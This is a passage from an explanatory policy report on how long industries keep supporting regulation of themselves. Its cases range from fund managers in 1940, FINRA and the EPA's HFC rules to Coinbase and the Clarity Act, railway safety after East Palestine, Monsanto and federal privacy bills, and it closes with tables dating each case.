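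Under that power the EPA set deadlines in 2023 for supermarkets, cold stores, air conditioners and other equipment. Several industry groups petitioned the agency to reconsider or went to court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). The EPA proposed loosening the rule in October 2025 and did so in May 2026. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) called the old deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic" and said the new ones would give businesses more refrigerants to choose from at lower cost.

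Supermarket chains supported the change, and AHRI opposed it. Its president, Stephen Yurek, argued that longer deadlines would raise prices by keeping up demand for older refrigerants while the AIM Act went on cutting their supply. Manufacturers also had a more direct interest in protecting their U.S. investment, which AHRI said the rule put at risk, as HPAC Engineering's *AHRI: EPA Refrigerant Rule Puts U.S. Manufacturing Investment at Risk* reported. Distributors of heating and cooling equipment also objected to the changes for supermarkets and cold stores, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. NRDC challenged the looser rule in court in July, which put environmental lawyers and equipment makers on the same side, as in the alliances Yandle described.

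### Does money already spent keep support alive?

A company cannot recover what it has already spent on complying with a rule, so whether it defends the rule depends on what it still has to pay and what it would lose if the rule were repealed. Suppose a rule costs an equipment maker 10, including 8 for a new production line, and gives it an advantage worth 4 over slower rivals. Before it builds the line, the rule leaves it 6 worse off, so it will support the rule only to avoid something harsher. Once the line is running, the remaining cost is 2 and the advantage is still 4, so the company is better off with the rule and will defend it even if no harsher law is likely.

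The equipment makers of 2026 fit this pattern, but supermarkets do not, because most had yet to buy the new equipment and a delay saved them money. The conflict over HFCs from 2015 to 2017 similarly divided producers that had invested in newer gases from those that had not.

Chemical makers had also spent heavily on testing and research, hundreds of millions of dollars a year according to Kepler in 2009. But test results for a chemical would remain useful in Europe and in lawsuits even if Congress weakened American law, and companies face the cost of reviewing new chemicals again with each product. Compliance spending therefore gave the council's members little reason to defend the law, and they continued to complain about the delays.

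There is little evidence for such a neat explanation. AHRI's public argument was about prices, and distributors argued much the same thing even though they had built no production lines. Companies also tend to defend a standard they already meet and resist the next one. In the early 1990s DuPont was selling hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a stopgap substitute that damaged the ozone layer less than CFCs did. When governments discussed phasing out these substitutes too, DuPont asked for a long delay so that it and its customers could recover their investment.

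## How firm is the support of financial firms for rules on their products?

Customers trust financial firms with their money, so fraud at one firm makes them doubt the others. American fund companies and securities dealers backed federal rules after the crash of 1929 and have mostly defended them since, though they resisted regulation of their fees. Crypto companies have asked for federal rules since 2021, but their support has depended more on the details of those rules. In January 2026 Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, turned against a bill it had wanted for years, chiefly over one clause.

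### Investment funds after the crash

An investment fund pools many people's money to buy shares and bonds. In the late 1920s American funds grew very fast, and many borrowed heavily. If a fund raised $40 from shareholders, borrowed $60 and bought $100 of shares, a 30% fall in their price left it with $70. Repaying the loan left its shareholders with $10, a loss of 75%. Goldman Sachs Trading Corporation, one of the best-known funds, sold its shares at $104 in 1928, and by 1932 they were worth less than $2. Some managers also used their funds to buy securities that their own banks could not sell elsewhere.

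In 1935 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets, to study investment funds. In March 1940 the SEC supported a strict bill that would have limited the size of funds and given the commission wide discretion. Fund managers attacked the bill at Senate hearings in April, but they did not ask Congress to abandon legislation. Within weeks they had agreed on a substitute with the SEC, and then testified for it. Both chambers passed the Investment Company Act without opposition, and President Roosevelt signed it on 22 August 1940.

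The act limited how much funds could borrow and stopped managers from buying from or selling to the funds they ran unless the SEC allowed it. At least 40% of each fund's directors had to be independent of the manager, and shareholders had to approve the manager's contract.

The managers gave their support partly because they feared the first bill and needed to win back customers. The rules were also easier on open-end funds, now usually called mutual funds, than on many closed-end funds. Open-end funds buy back their shares on demand, which closed-end funds do not, and most had little debt, so the borrowing limits restricted them less. The act even protected dealers from competition by requiring them all to charge the price printed in the fund's prospectus, so none could attract customers by taking a smaller commission.

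### The fight over fees

Mutual funds held less than half a billion dollars in 1940 and about $35 billion in 1965. Many managers still charged about 0.5% a year, whatever the size of the fund. At that rate a manager earned $50,000 from a $10 million fund and $5 million from a $1 billion fund, although choosing shares for the larger fund did not take a hundred times as much work.

The shareholder votes and independent directors that the 1940 act relied on seldom brought fees down. In 1966 the SEC asked Congress to require reasonable fees, let courts enforce that requirement, and cap sales charges at 5%, when buyers commonly paid 8.5%. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body, fought these proposals, and a bill that passed the Senate in 1968 died in the House. A compromise that became law in December 1970 gave managers a "fiduciary duty" to their funds over fees, meaning they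 had to put the fund's interests first. An investor who thought a fee was too high had to sue and prove it, and in the next forty years no investor won a judgment.

The institute took a similar position after the 2008 financial crisis, when customers rushed to withdraw from money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to require these funds either to let their share price move or to hold a reserve against losses. The institute opposed the plan, and in August 2012 Schapiro dropped it because too few commissioners supported it.

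The fund companies did not attack the 1940 act in either fight. They had asked for rules against self-dealing and heavy debt, but never for limits on fees, so opposing such limits did not reverse their request. NBC was in a similar position when it fought the network rules in the 1940s. A regulator that wants to control prices, or make a popular product less attractive, should expect opposition even from firms that sincerely support the existing law.

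Congress let the securities dealers' own association set the limit on sales charges. In the 1970s the association set it at 8.5%, the level the SEC had complained about.

### Self-regulation under the SEC

The dealers' association got its powers from the Maloney Act of June 1938. Dealers had written a code of conduct under an emergency law of 1933 that let industries regulate themselves. The Supreme Court struck down that law in May 1935, and leading dealers wanted another way to enforce a code on firms that cheated customers. The SEC also needed help because it could not easily inspect thousands of small dealers across the country. The SEC's chairman, William Douglas, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door in the hope of never needing it.

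The act let dealers form an association, register it with the SEC, write rules and punish members who broke them. Members could refuse trade discounts to outsiders, so few dealers could afford to stay out. Since 1983 nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has had to join.

The association merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. FINRA sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It also writes rules, most of which need the SEC's approval after public comment. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The firms FINRA supervises provide most of its funding, but people from outside the industry hold a majority of its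 board seats.

Investors have good reason to worry about who pays. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. By keeping to quarters, the dealers kept a wider gap between the prices at which they bought and sold. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association, which ran Nasdaq as well as policing it, had failed to act on signs of this. Later the association and then FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm repeatedly without discovering his fraud, and Madoff had himself held posts in the association. (The SEC missed the fraud too, so direct government supervision was no guarantee.)

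Some firms object that FINRA has too much power for a private body. Alpine Securities, a small broker, argued in court that FINRA was exercising government authority without government accountability. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. These complaints are relevant to AI because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA.

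Dealers accepted FINRA and its predecessor for much the same reasons aircraft makers accepted certification, and also because the SEC would probably have regulated them directly otherwise.

### Coinbase and FTX ask for rules

When crypto companies started out, nobody had settled which tokens were legally securities and which were commodities. If a token counts as a security, like a share, its issuer must register it and an exchange that lists it needs the SEC's approval. If it counts as a commodity, like wheat or gold, it falls under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency that supervises futures contracts but has only limited power over ordinary buying and selling.

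In September 2021 the SEC threatened to sue Coinbase over Lend, a planned service that would pay customers about 4% a year on a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase cancelled Lend, and on 14 October it published a proposal asking Congress to treat crypto-assets as a separate category with a single federal regulator and a self-regulatory body. The proposal included disclosure to customers and protection against fraud, so Coinbase was asking for binding rules, although its trouble with the SEC gave it an obvious motive to ask for a new regulator.

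FTX, a rival exchange, preferred the CFTC. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told the Senate Agriculture Committee in February 2022 that the agency should supervise crypto trading. In August the committee's leaders, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, introduced a bill to give the agency that role, and Bankman-Fried lobbied for the bill. It would have required exchanges to register, keep customers' money separate from their own, and avoid conflicts of interest. Some in the industry accused Bankman-Fried of supporting rules that would hurt decentralised finance, in which people trade through software without a company in the middle. Decentralised finance competed with FTX, and complying with the rules would have been harder for it.

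FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had secretly lent customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was missing about $8 billion. The Senate bill did not pass, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. FTX had publicly supported a rule to keep customers' money separate while already breaking it. It probably did want the CFTC's approval, which would have reassured customers and politicians, but its support for the rule was no evidence of how it treated customers' money.

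### The stablecoin law

The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, and dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. Congress then took up stablecoins. A stablecoin issuer gives customers a token for each dollar they hand over and invests the dollars. It can fail if customers want their money back faster than it can sell the investments.

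The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to back every token with cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and to publish what they hold. Only approved issuers may issue stablecoins for use by Americans, with some exceptions, according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *On the Motion to Proceed S. 1582*. Issuers may not pay interest to people who hold their tokens.

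The industry wanted this law, but Democrats nearly stopped it. Several Democrats, including early co-sponsors, voted against taking up the bill after the Trump family's crypto business released its own stablecoin. The technology writer Molly White noted in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* that one of them, Ruben Gallego, had received $10 million in support from crypto political groups in 2024. The Senate passed an amended version by 68 votes to 30 in June.

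Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, had long supported a federal law. It already reported on its reserves every month, so the new duties cost it less than they cost rivals with riskier or less transparent reserves. Whatever Circle's motives, holders gain if the assets behind their tokens are safe.

### One clause in the Clarity Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would settle which regulator oversees which tokens. According to Amendment's bill-tracking page, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a token would move from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain, the shared ledger that records its owners, was certified as "mature". Exchanges, brokers and dealers would have to register, protect customers' assets and follow anti-fraud rules. The House passed the bill on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with more than 70 Democrats in favour.

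In the Senate, banks objected to a gap left by the GENIUS Act. The law stops a stablecoin's issuer from paying interest, but it does not clearly stop an exchange from paying customers "rewards" for keeping the stablecoin in their accounts. Circle earns interest on the assets behind USDC and shares it with Coinbase, which can pass some on to customers. At 4% a year, a customer with $10,000 in USDC would receive $400, far more than an ordinary bank account usually pays. Banks feared losing the low-cost deposits they use to make loans. Coinbase also had a lot to lose, since stablecoins brought it about $355 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a fifth of its revenue.

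The Senate Banking Committee's revised text in January 2026 restricted rewards for simply holding a stablecoin, and some proposed amendments went further. On 14 January, the day before the committee was due to vote, Coinbase withdrew its support. "We'd rather have no bill than a bad bill," wrote its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, who later blamed the banks, according to TechYes (2026). His most prominent complaint was the rewards clause, but he also objected to how the text treated tokenised shares, decentralised finance and the CFTC's powers. The committee postponed its meeting within hours, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports. Other firms, including the exchange Kraken and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, wanted the bill to go ahead.

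The clause was mainly meant to protect bank deposits, so it would not have protected Coinbase's customers in any obvious way. Supporters could argue that people would mistake a stablecoin paying 4% for an insured account, but the banks mostly argued about lending. Coinbase's withdrawal of support is therefore poor evidence that the company opposed customer protection, though it does show that a firm can stop supporting a law of several hundred pages over a single source of income.

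### From January to December 2026

The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its part of the bill in late January without Democratic support. Republicans voted down a government ethics amendment that Democrats wanted because of the Trump family's crypto businesses. Fortune (2026) quoted Senator Cory Booker, the Democrats' lead negotiator, saying the White House had made agreement "infinitely harder".

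Coinbase rejected another draft over the same restrictions. In May, Senators Thom Tillis and Angela Alsobrooks negotiated a compromise that would restrict rewards resembling bank interest but allow rewards for activity, such as making payments. The Banking Committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 9 on 14 May, and Alsobrooks and Gallego were the only Democrats in favour, as Schoeff reported in *Senate Banking approves crypto market structure bill*. The banks kept opposing the rewards language, and Alsobrooks said she would not support the bill on the floor without a concrete ethics rule.

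By September Coinbase wanted the bill passed. Its vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, called it "the best opportunity we have ever had" to regulate crypto (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). On 15 September a Senate motion to take up the bill, which needed 60 votes, failed by 49 to 50 (Stablecoin Insider, *CLARITY Act Cloture*, 2026). No Democrat voted for it. Davis-Diver's sharply critical *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026) reports that three Republicans opposed it out of concern for lending by community banks, and that Tillis also changed his vote to no as a procedural step.

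As of December 2026, the CLARITY Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate finds 60 votes and passes it. Even if the Senate votes to take up the bill, it must still consider amendments, clear another 60-vote test and hold a final vote, and the House must accept the Senate's changes. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought a revised Democratic bill more likely than passage this year, and noted reports that House Democrats were discussing one.

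Banks and crypto exchanges are looking to the SEC and CFTC for answers, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). Agency rules could give the industry much of what it wants for now, but it wanted a statute mainly because a later administration could reverse those rules.

### What the industry spent on elections

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest is Fairshake, whose main backers are Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz.

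| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by crypto super PACs | More than $130 million | About $170 million |
| Ohio Senate race | About $40 million; Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, lost | About $64 million; Brown won |
| Results the industry could point to | 53 of 58 candidates elected | 86 of 93 races won, by Fairshake's count |

Estimates of the crypto industry's election spending for 2026 differ because they measure different things. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) gives a total of $170.5 million by election day, of which $125.5 million helped Republicans and $45 million helped Democrats. Lang and Price's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (2026) puts the industry's spending at roughly $200 million, and at about half a billion dollars over two elections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500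 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) instead counts donations by crypto companies, which reached $189 million by mid-2026, including $56.2 million to a group supporting Trump.

The success rates exaggerate the power of this money because Fairshake spent small sums on many candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 of the safe races and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost, including Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Its one general-election win in a competitive race was in Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn.

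### Did political strength change what the industry would accept?

In both 2021 and 2026, the government wanted to stop Coinbase from paying customers for holding stablecoins. Coinbase gave up the product within weeks in 2021, but in 2026 it helped to stop a Senate committee from voting. In between, the crypto industry had become one of the largest spenders in American politics. The economist Steven Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, treats this change as an alarming example of how a growing industry gains power over its own regulation.

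The comparison is suggestive, but in 2021 the SEC could have taken Coinbase to court, whereas in 2026 senators were still drafting a bill that Coinbase could hope to change. Kraken and Andreessen Horowitz, which were on the same side of politics as Coinbase but had less to lose from the clause, publicly supported the bill. This suggests that Coinbase's stablecoin income mattered more than political confidence.

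Political strength did make it easier for Coinbase to reject the bill. After the 2024 election, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against the company, and the agency's new chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised the crypto industry. By January 2026 Coinbase had little to fear from regulators, so it could do without a bill, at least until the next president took office.

The money did less to persuade opponents. More than 70 House Democrats backed the Clarity Act in 2025, when Brown's defeat was a recent warning, but no Senate Democrat voted to take it up in September 2026. Jon Ossoff, who was defending a competitive seat in Georgia, voted no. The ethics dispute had made the bill politically risky for any Democrat to support, and crypto money could not change that. After its losses in November, the industry will negotiate with a less friendly Congress, but Republicans will control the SEC until at least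 January 2029. If a Democratic bill contains strict duties, crypto firms may well prefer to wait.

### Protecting customers and making a product legitimate

A protective rule requires a firm to do something for its customers, such as keeping their money separate or holding enough assets to repay them. A legitimising rule establishes that a product is lawful and assigns it a regulator, which helps the firm sell to banks, pension funds and cautious members of the public. Many statutes do both. For example, the GENIUS Act's reserve rule makes a stablecoin safer to hold and also lets its issuer advertise federal supervision.

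| Firms | Customer protection they supported | Legitimacy they sought |
|---|---|---|
| Fund managers, 1940 | Limits on debt and on trading with their own funds | Federal registration after a scandal |
| Securities dealers, 1938 | An enforceable code of conduct | Membership of an approved association |
| Coinbase, 2021 | Disclosure and rules against fraud | A separate legal category with one regulator |
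| FTX, 2022 | Separation of customers' money, which it was not practising | Approval by the CFTC |
| Circle, 2025 | Full reserves and regular reports | A legal status for stablecoins |
| Coinbase, 2026 | Registration and safeguards for customers' assets | A statute that the next administration could not easily undo |

Critics of the Clarity Act think the crypto industry accepted the bill's protections to gain legitimacy but kept them weak. NPR reports that they believe the industry chose the CFTC as its regulator to avoid heavy scrutiny, which industry executives deny. Members of both parties also worried that parts of the bill would excuse the businesses behind decentralised platforms from maintaining systems to stop money laundering, according to NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms*.

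The best test would be a bill that protected customers without settling the legal status of tokens in the industry's favour. If Coinbase supported such a bill, it would be hard to doubt its concern for customers, but Congress has never voted on one. The fund managers faced something closer to this test in 1940, because funds were already legal and the act mainly added restrictions. They accepted it, though under the threat of a harsher one.

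### When did support end?

| Case | Support begins | Statute | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | Spring 1940 | August 1940, a few months later | No campaign against the act's core duties; resisted fee limits from the late 1960s |
| Securities dealers | 1935, when their code lapsed | June 1938, about 3 years later | No campaign by the main trade bodies to end supervised self-regulation |
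| FTX | February 2022 | None | November 2022, after 9 months, when the firm collapsed |
| Coinbase, on market structure | October 2021 | None by December 2026 | January 2026, after 4 years 3 months, or not yet |

Coinbase appears to have supported regulation for just over five years without getting the law it asked for. Its support would have ended in January if Armstrong meant it when he said he preferred no law to the January text, which contained the kind of rules his company had requested. But Coinbase kept negotiating over the clause and was publicly urging the Senate to pass the bill eight months later, which suggests it was bargaining.

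## What happens when an industry asks for rules and no law follows?

Coinbase has wanted a crypto law since 2021 and still does not have one. The other industries discussed so far are mostly ones that got their law, partly because failed requests are harder to find in the record. The missing cases probably include those where industry support ended soonest, because a trade body that turns against a bill early may help defeat it.

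Leaving out industries that never got a law can greatly distort the average. Suppose ten industries ask for safety rules in the same year. Four get a law after 5 years and begin attacking it 15 years after asking. The other six change their minds after 3 years, and their bills die. Anyone who studies only the four laws will conclude that support lasts 15 years, but the average for all ten industries is 7.8 years.

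The failed requests that people remember are not typical either. The three described here are well documented because one followed a disaster, a newspaper investigated another, and the third involved some of the world's largest companies.

### Rail safety after East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Eleven of the derailed cars carried hazardous materials. Three days later, acting partly on the railway's advice, officials burned off the vinyl chloride in five of them. Nearly 5,000 people had to leave their homes, and the clean-up cost more than $800 million (Troy, 2024, *Pennsylvania legislators lead the way in slow-moving efforts to tighten rail safety*).

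On 1 March three Democratic and three Republican senators introduced the Railway Safety Act. It would require detectors for overheating bearings, require at least two crew members on most freight trains, raise fines and tighten the rules for hazardous cargo.

Three weeks later, Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Alan Shaw, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Testimony of Alan Shaw* (2023), he supported several of the bill's provisions, including more industry-funded training for emergency crews and a faster phase-out of older tank cars. He backed standards for trackside sensors only "in principle" and did not mention the two-person crew. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether he supported the bill, he said he supported "a number of provisions", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Norfolk Southern CEO Dodges Question On Support For Railway Reform Bill*.

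Shaw also encouraged Congress to set stricter standards for tank car design than the bill did. This would have cost the railways little, because customers and leasing companies own nearly all of North America's roughly 437,000 tank cars, as Jefferies (2023) told the same hearing in *Testimony of Ian Jefferies*. Only support for the training fees and the sensor standards, which would bind the railways themselves, could have begun a period in which the industry supported regulation of itself.

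Ian Jefferies, head of the Association of American Railroads, the main trade body, called it "categorically false" that railways broadly opposed more safety regulation. But he complained that some people were using the accident to push changes that would not have prevented it, and warned that costly rules would move freight onto trucks, which he considered less safe. The largest railways had already promised to install about 1,000 more bearing detectors and to stop trains at lower bearing temperatures.

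The committee approved an amended bill on 10 May. In the Association of American Railroads' *AAR Statement on Senate Commerce Rail Safety Act Vote* (2023), Jefferies said that railways "support items of this bill", but he objected to its provisions on crews, hazardous cargo, detectors and manual inspections. Those provisions contained most of the duties the bill placed on railways.

His argument was stronger on crews than on detectors. Three people were in the cab when the train derailed at East Palestine. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration had dropped a proposed crew rule because its data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. But an overheated bearing caused the derailment, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended new requirements for detectors.

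### Why the rail bill stalled

The Senate never voted on the rail safety bill. NOTUS's *Why the Rail Safety Push Stalled Out in Congress* (2024) reported that the sponsors thought they had the 60 votes they needed, but that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had not committed to a vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had led the Senate Commerce Committee, later counted only seven Republicans publicly in favour, which left the bill two votes short, according to the committee's *During Week of East Palestine Derailment Anniversary, Cantwell Urges Commerce Chair* (2025). Republican leaders in the House kept a companion bill off the calendar.

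The bill's sponsors blamed industry lobbyists. Norfolk Southern and CSX, another large railway, spent $3.9 million on lobbying in 2023, but Troy found it unclear what the two companies were asking for on this bill. The margin was two votes, so firm support from the railways might have been enough to pass it.

Shaw, who had spoken of "achieving a meaningful and effective new law," was no longer at Norfolk Southern by the time the bill returned. The board had dismissed him in September 2024 over a relationship with the company's chief lawyer, and the company had then agreed to an $85 billion merger with Union Pacific. The Federal Railroad Administration had also issued a two-person crew rule in April 2024. A later administration could repeal that rule much more easily than a statute, which gave the railways another reason to keep the requirement out of the law.

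When senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026, the trade body urged Congress to reject "backwards-looking, one-size-fits-all mandates", according to Progressive Railroading's *Senators reintroduce Railway Safety Act* (2026). The Alliance for Chemical Distribution, a group of railway customers, supported the bill. Its members had complained for years of poor service and a shrinking rail workforce, and they would not have to hire the second crew member.

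President Trump endorsed the bill in May, while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. On 21 May the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport funding bill (Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). Jefferies called it "particularly misguided" because 2025 had been the safest year in freight rail history by several measures. He also thought it hypocritical to require train crews by law in a bill that made way for driverless trucks (FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included in transportation*).

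The two sides chose statistics from different periods. Jefferies had told the Senate in 2023 that the train accident rate fell 28% between 2000 and 2022, while Cantwell said it rose 32% between 2013 and 2023. Both can be right if most of the improvement came before 2013.

In July the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach the rail safety measure to any extension of transport funding. Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired one of the Senate committees involved, was leaning against adding it (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*). Congress extended the funding only until 11 December 2026. The full House had not voted on the larger bill by early November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair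 the transportation committee from January, wants to start from the same bill.

The rail bill had its best political chance in 2026, three years after the accident, when the railways opposed it most openly.

### Monsanto asks for rules on modified food

In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush to ask for federal rules on genetically modified food. In *Biotechnology Food*, a *New York Times* investigation, Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) called the request unusual because the Reagan administration was cutting regulation in other industries. One of the visitors, Leonard Guarraia, told them, "There were no products at the time." Rules on food that nobody yet sold cost Monsanto almost nothing, and federal oversight might reassure shoppers by the time the company had something to sell.

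The White House published the government's basic approach in June 1986, months before Monsanto's visit, so Monsanto cannot have inspired it. The *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* assigned regulation of the new products to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Agriculture and the EPA under existing laws. A year later the Department of Agriculture began requiring permits for field trials of many modified plants. Monsanto therefore got some binding rules, but Congress passed no law on the safety of the food.

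The FDA published its own policy in May 1992. It would treat food from modified plants like any other food and hold the producer responsible for its safety. A company needed approval in advance only if it added a substance that differed significantly from those already in food. Otherwise, consulting the agency was voluntary. The *Times* article reports that the policy left testing to the companies and ruled out labels because they might suggest reason for concern.

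Three FDA toxicologists had wanted more testing, and wrote that the chance of accidental changes in the plants justified "a limited traditional toxicological study". According to Eichenwald and colleagues, Monsanto's executives had foreseen such concerns in the 1980s and thought them reasonable, but the company now dismissed them.

By 1992 Monsanto had much more to lose from mandatory testing, because any delay would now hold up a product. Calgene, a smaller rival, was preparing a modified tomato that went on sale in 1994, and Monsanto's soybeans followed in 1996. Will Carpenter, the head of Monsanto's biotechnology strategy group, had left that post in 1991. The threat of a harsher law was also small, because the White House was looking for rules to remove. Vice President Dan Quayle announced the FDA policy as part of that effort.

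It is unclear how much Monsanto changed its position. The account of the 1986 meeting relies on what participants remembered years later, and a private visit does not meet the test of public support. The company may also have mainly wanted a federal assurance that its food was safe. If so, its position changed little, because the 1992 policy gave it that assurance with few duties attached.

Whether the lighter policy was a mistake is a separate dispute. A federal court upheld it in 2000, finding that the FDA's leaders could overrule their staff. In a comment to the White House, the Hoover Institution argued that American regulation of gene-spliced crops was already stricter than the scientific consensus justified, because the technique extended older ways of altering plants. In January 2001 the FDA itself proposed more oversight, under which companies would have to notify it before selling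 a modified food, but it never completed the rule.

Congress legislated only under pressure from a state law. Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food took effect on 1 July 2016, and four weeks later President Obama signed a federal disclosure law that overrode it. Large food makers supported the federal law.

### Consumer privacy after California's law

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018 to keep a stricter privacy measure off the ballot. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put the measure to the state's voters, and agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed a law in time. Google, Facebook and AT&T had each given $200,000 to the campaign against his measure.

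Three months later, representatives of Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Google, Twitter and the cable company Charter told the Senate Commerce Committee that they supported a federal privacy law. On 10 September 2019, 51 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, wrote to congressional leaders asking for such a law. The signers included the heads of Amazon, AT&T and IBM. Their proposal would let people see, correct and delete the data companies held on them. It would also override state privacy laws and prevent individuals from suing.

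The proposal included binding duties as well as pre-emption, so it counts as a request for regulation. But the duties would have cost many of the signers little, because the European Union's data protection law had applied since May 2018 and already required companies with European customers to give those customers similar rights. American chemical makers were in the same position when they asked for a stronger law after the European Union adopted REACH.

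The industry's response to a bill with strict federal minimum duties would have distinguished the two motives. Cantwell introduced such a bill in November 2019. It let states pass stricter laws and let people sue, both of which the chief executives had ruled out. No large trade body made such a bill its goal.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise that would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for listed purposes, overridden most state privacy laws, and let people sue after a two-year delay. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to letting people sue. While the bill was pending, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, urged Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law. Apple relied far less on advertising than Google and Facebook, so limits on data would have hurt its rivals more, just as Alcoa expected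 the climate bill to hurt Noranda.

The 2022 bill failed more because of objections from two senior members of Congress than because of industry opposition. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to bring it to a vote, saying it did not guarantee the protections her state already had. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

Cantwell and the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Like the earlier bill, it would have overridden most state privacy laws in return for federal duties and a right to sue. Civil rights groups dropped their support after a revised draft removed protections against discrimination. In June a House committee cancelled its vote shortly before the meeting because Republican leaders objected to the bill. McMorris Rodgers left Congress that winter.

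Meanwhile the states had become less of a threat to companies. Virginia passed a privacy law in 2021 that did not let individuals sue, and Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist had given the bill's sponsor the first draft. Many other states adopted similar laws. When three more took effect in January 2026, about twenty states had general privacy laws, but there was still no federal one. Companies had more laws to follow than in 2018, which gave them a reason to keep asking Congress for a single standard. But most of the state laws were milder than the federal compromises, so companies had less reason to accept a right to sue in exchange for replacing them.

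The companies' conduct suggests that most would accept modest privacy rules in exchange for having state law overridden, but did not want strict rules for their own sake. Apple's support for privacy rules went further, though it also had a commercial reason. The fight over AI law now centres on the same exchange.

### Dating the three cases

| Case | Request | Statute | End of support | Length of support |
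|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways' trade body | May 2023, for parts of a bill | None by December 2026 | May 2026, when it attacked the Act | About 3 years, if its support counts at all |
| Monsanto | Late 1986, in private | None on food safety | By May 1992 | About 5½ years |
| Technology companies on privacy | September 2018 | None by January 2026 | No clear end | At least 7 years 3 months |

The railways' position may have changed less over the three years than it appears, because their trade body had opposed crew rules and extra inspections from the start. It praised the committee's work in 2023 but had stopped doing so by 2026.

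The privacy figure depends heavily on where the count begins. Microsoft publicly asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law in November 2005, already worried about conflicting state laws. Starting the count then would add almost 13 years. Microsoft could keep asking with little burden, since Congress never passed such a law for the company to obey.

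## What closes a window, and how long does it take?

Thirteen of the industry requests for binding rules described so far have a usable starting date, including the technology companies' campaign for a privacy law. Support for these rules lasted from nine months to more than a century. In the table, a plus sign marks a window that was still open when the record stops, so the figure is a minimum. The record stops in December 2026 for most of these windows, but in 1943 for radio, 2015 for CFCs and January 2026 for privacy.

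| Request | Opened | Statute | Reversal | Request to statute | Statute to campaign | Request to reversal | Why it closed, or has stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX, crypto trading | Feb 2022 | None | Nov 2022 | – | – | 9 months | Bankruptcy |
| Railways, safety | May 2023 | None | May 2026 | – | – | 3 years | Crew and inspection duties came closer to passing |
| Coinbase, crypto trading | Oct 2021 | None | Jan 2026, or none | – | – | 4 years 3 months, or 5 years 1 month+ | A clause threatened its stablecoin income |
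| Monsanto, modified food | Late 1986 | None | By May 1992 | – | – | 5½ years | Products were nearly ready to sell |
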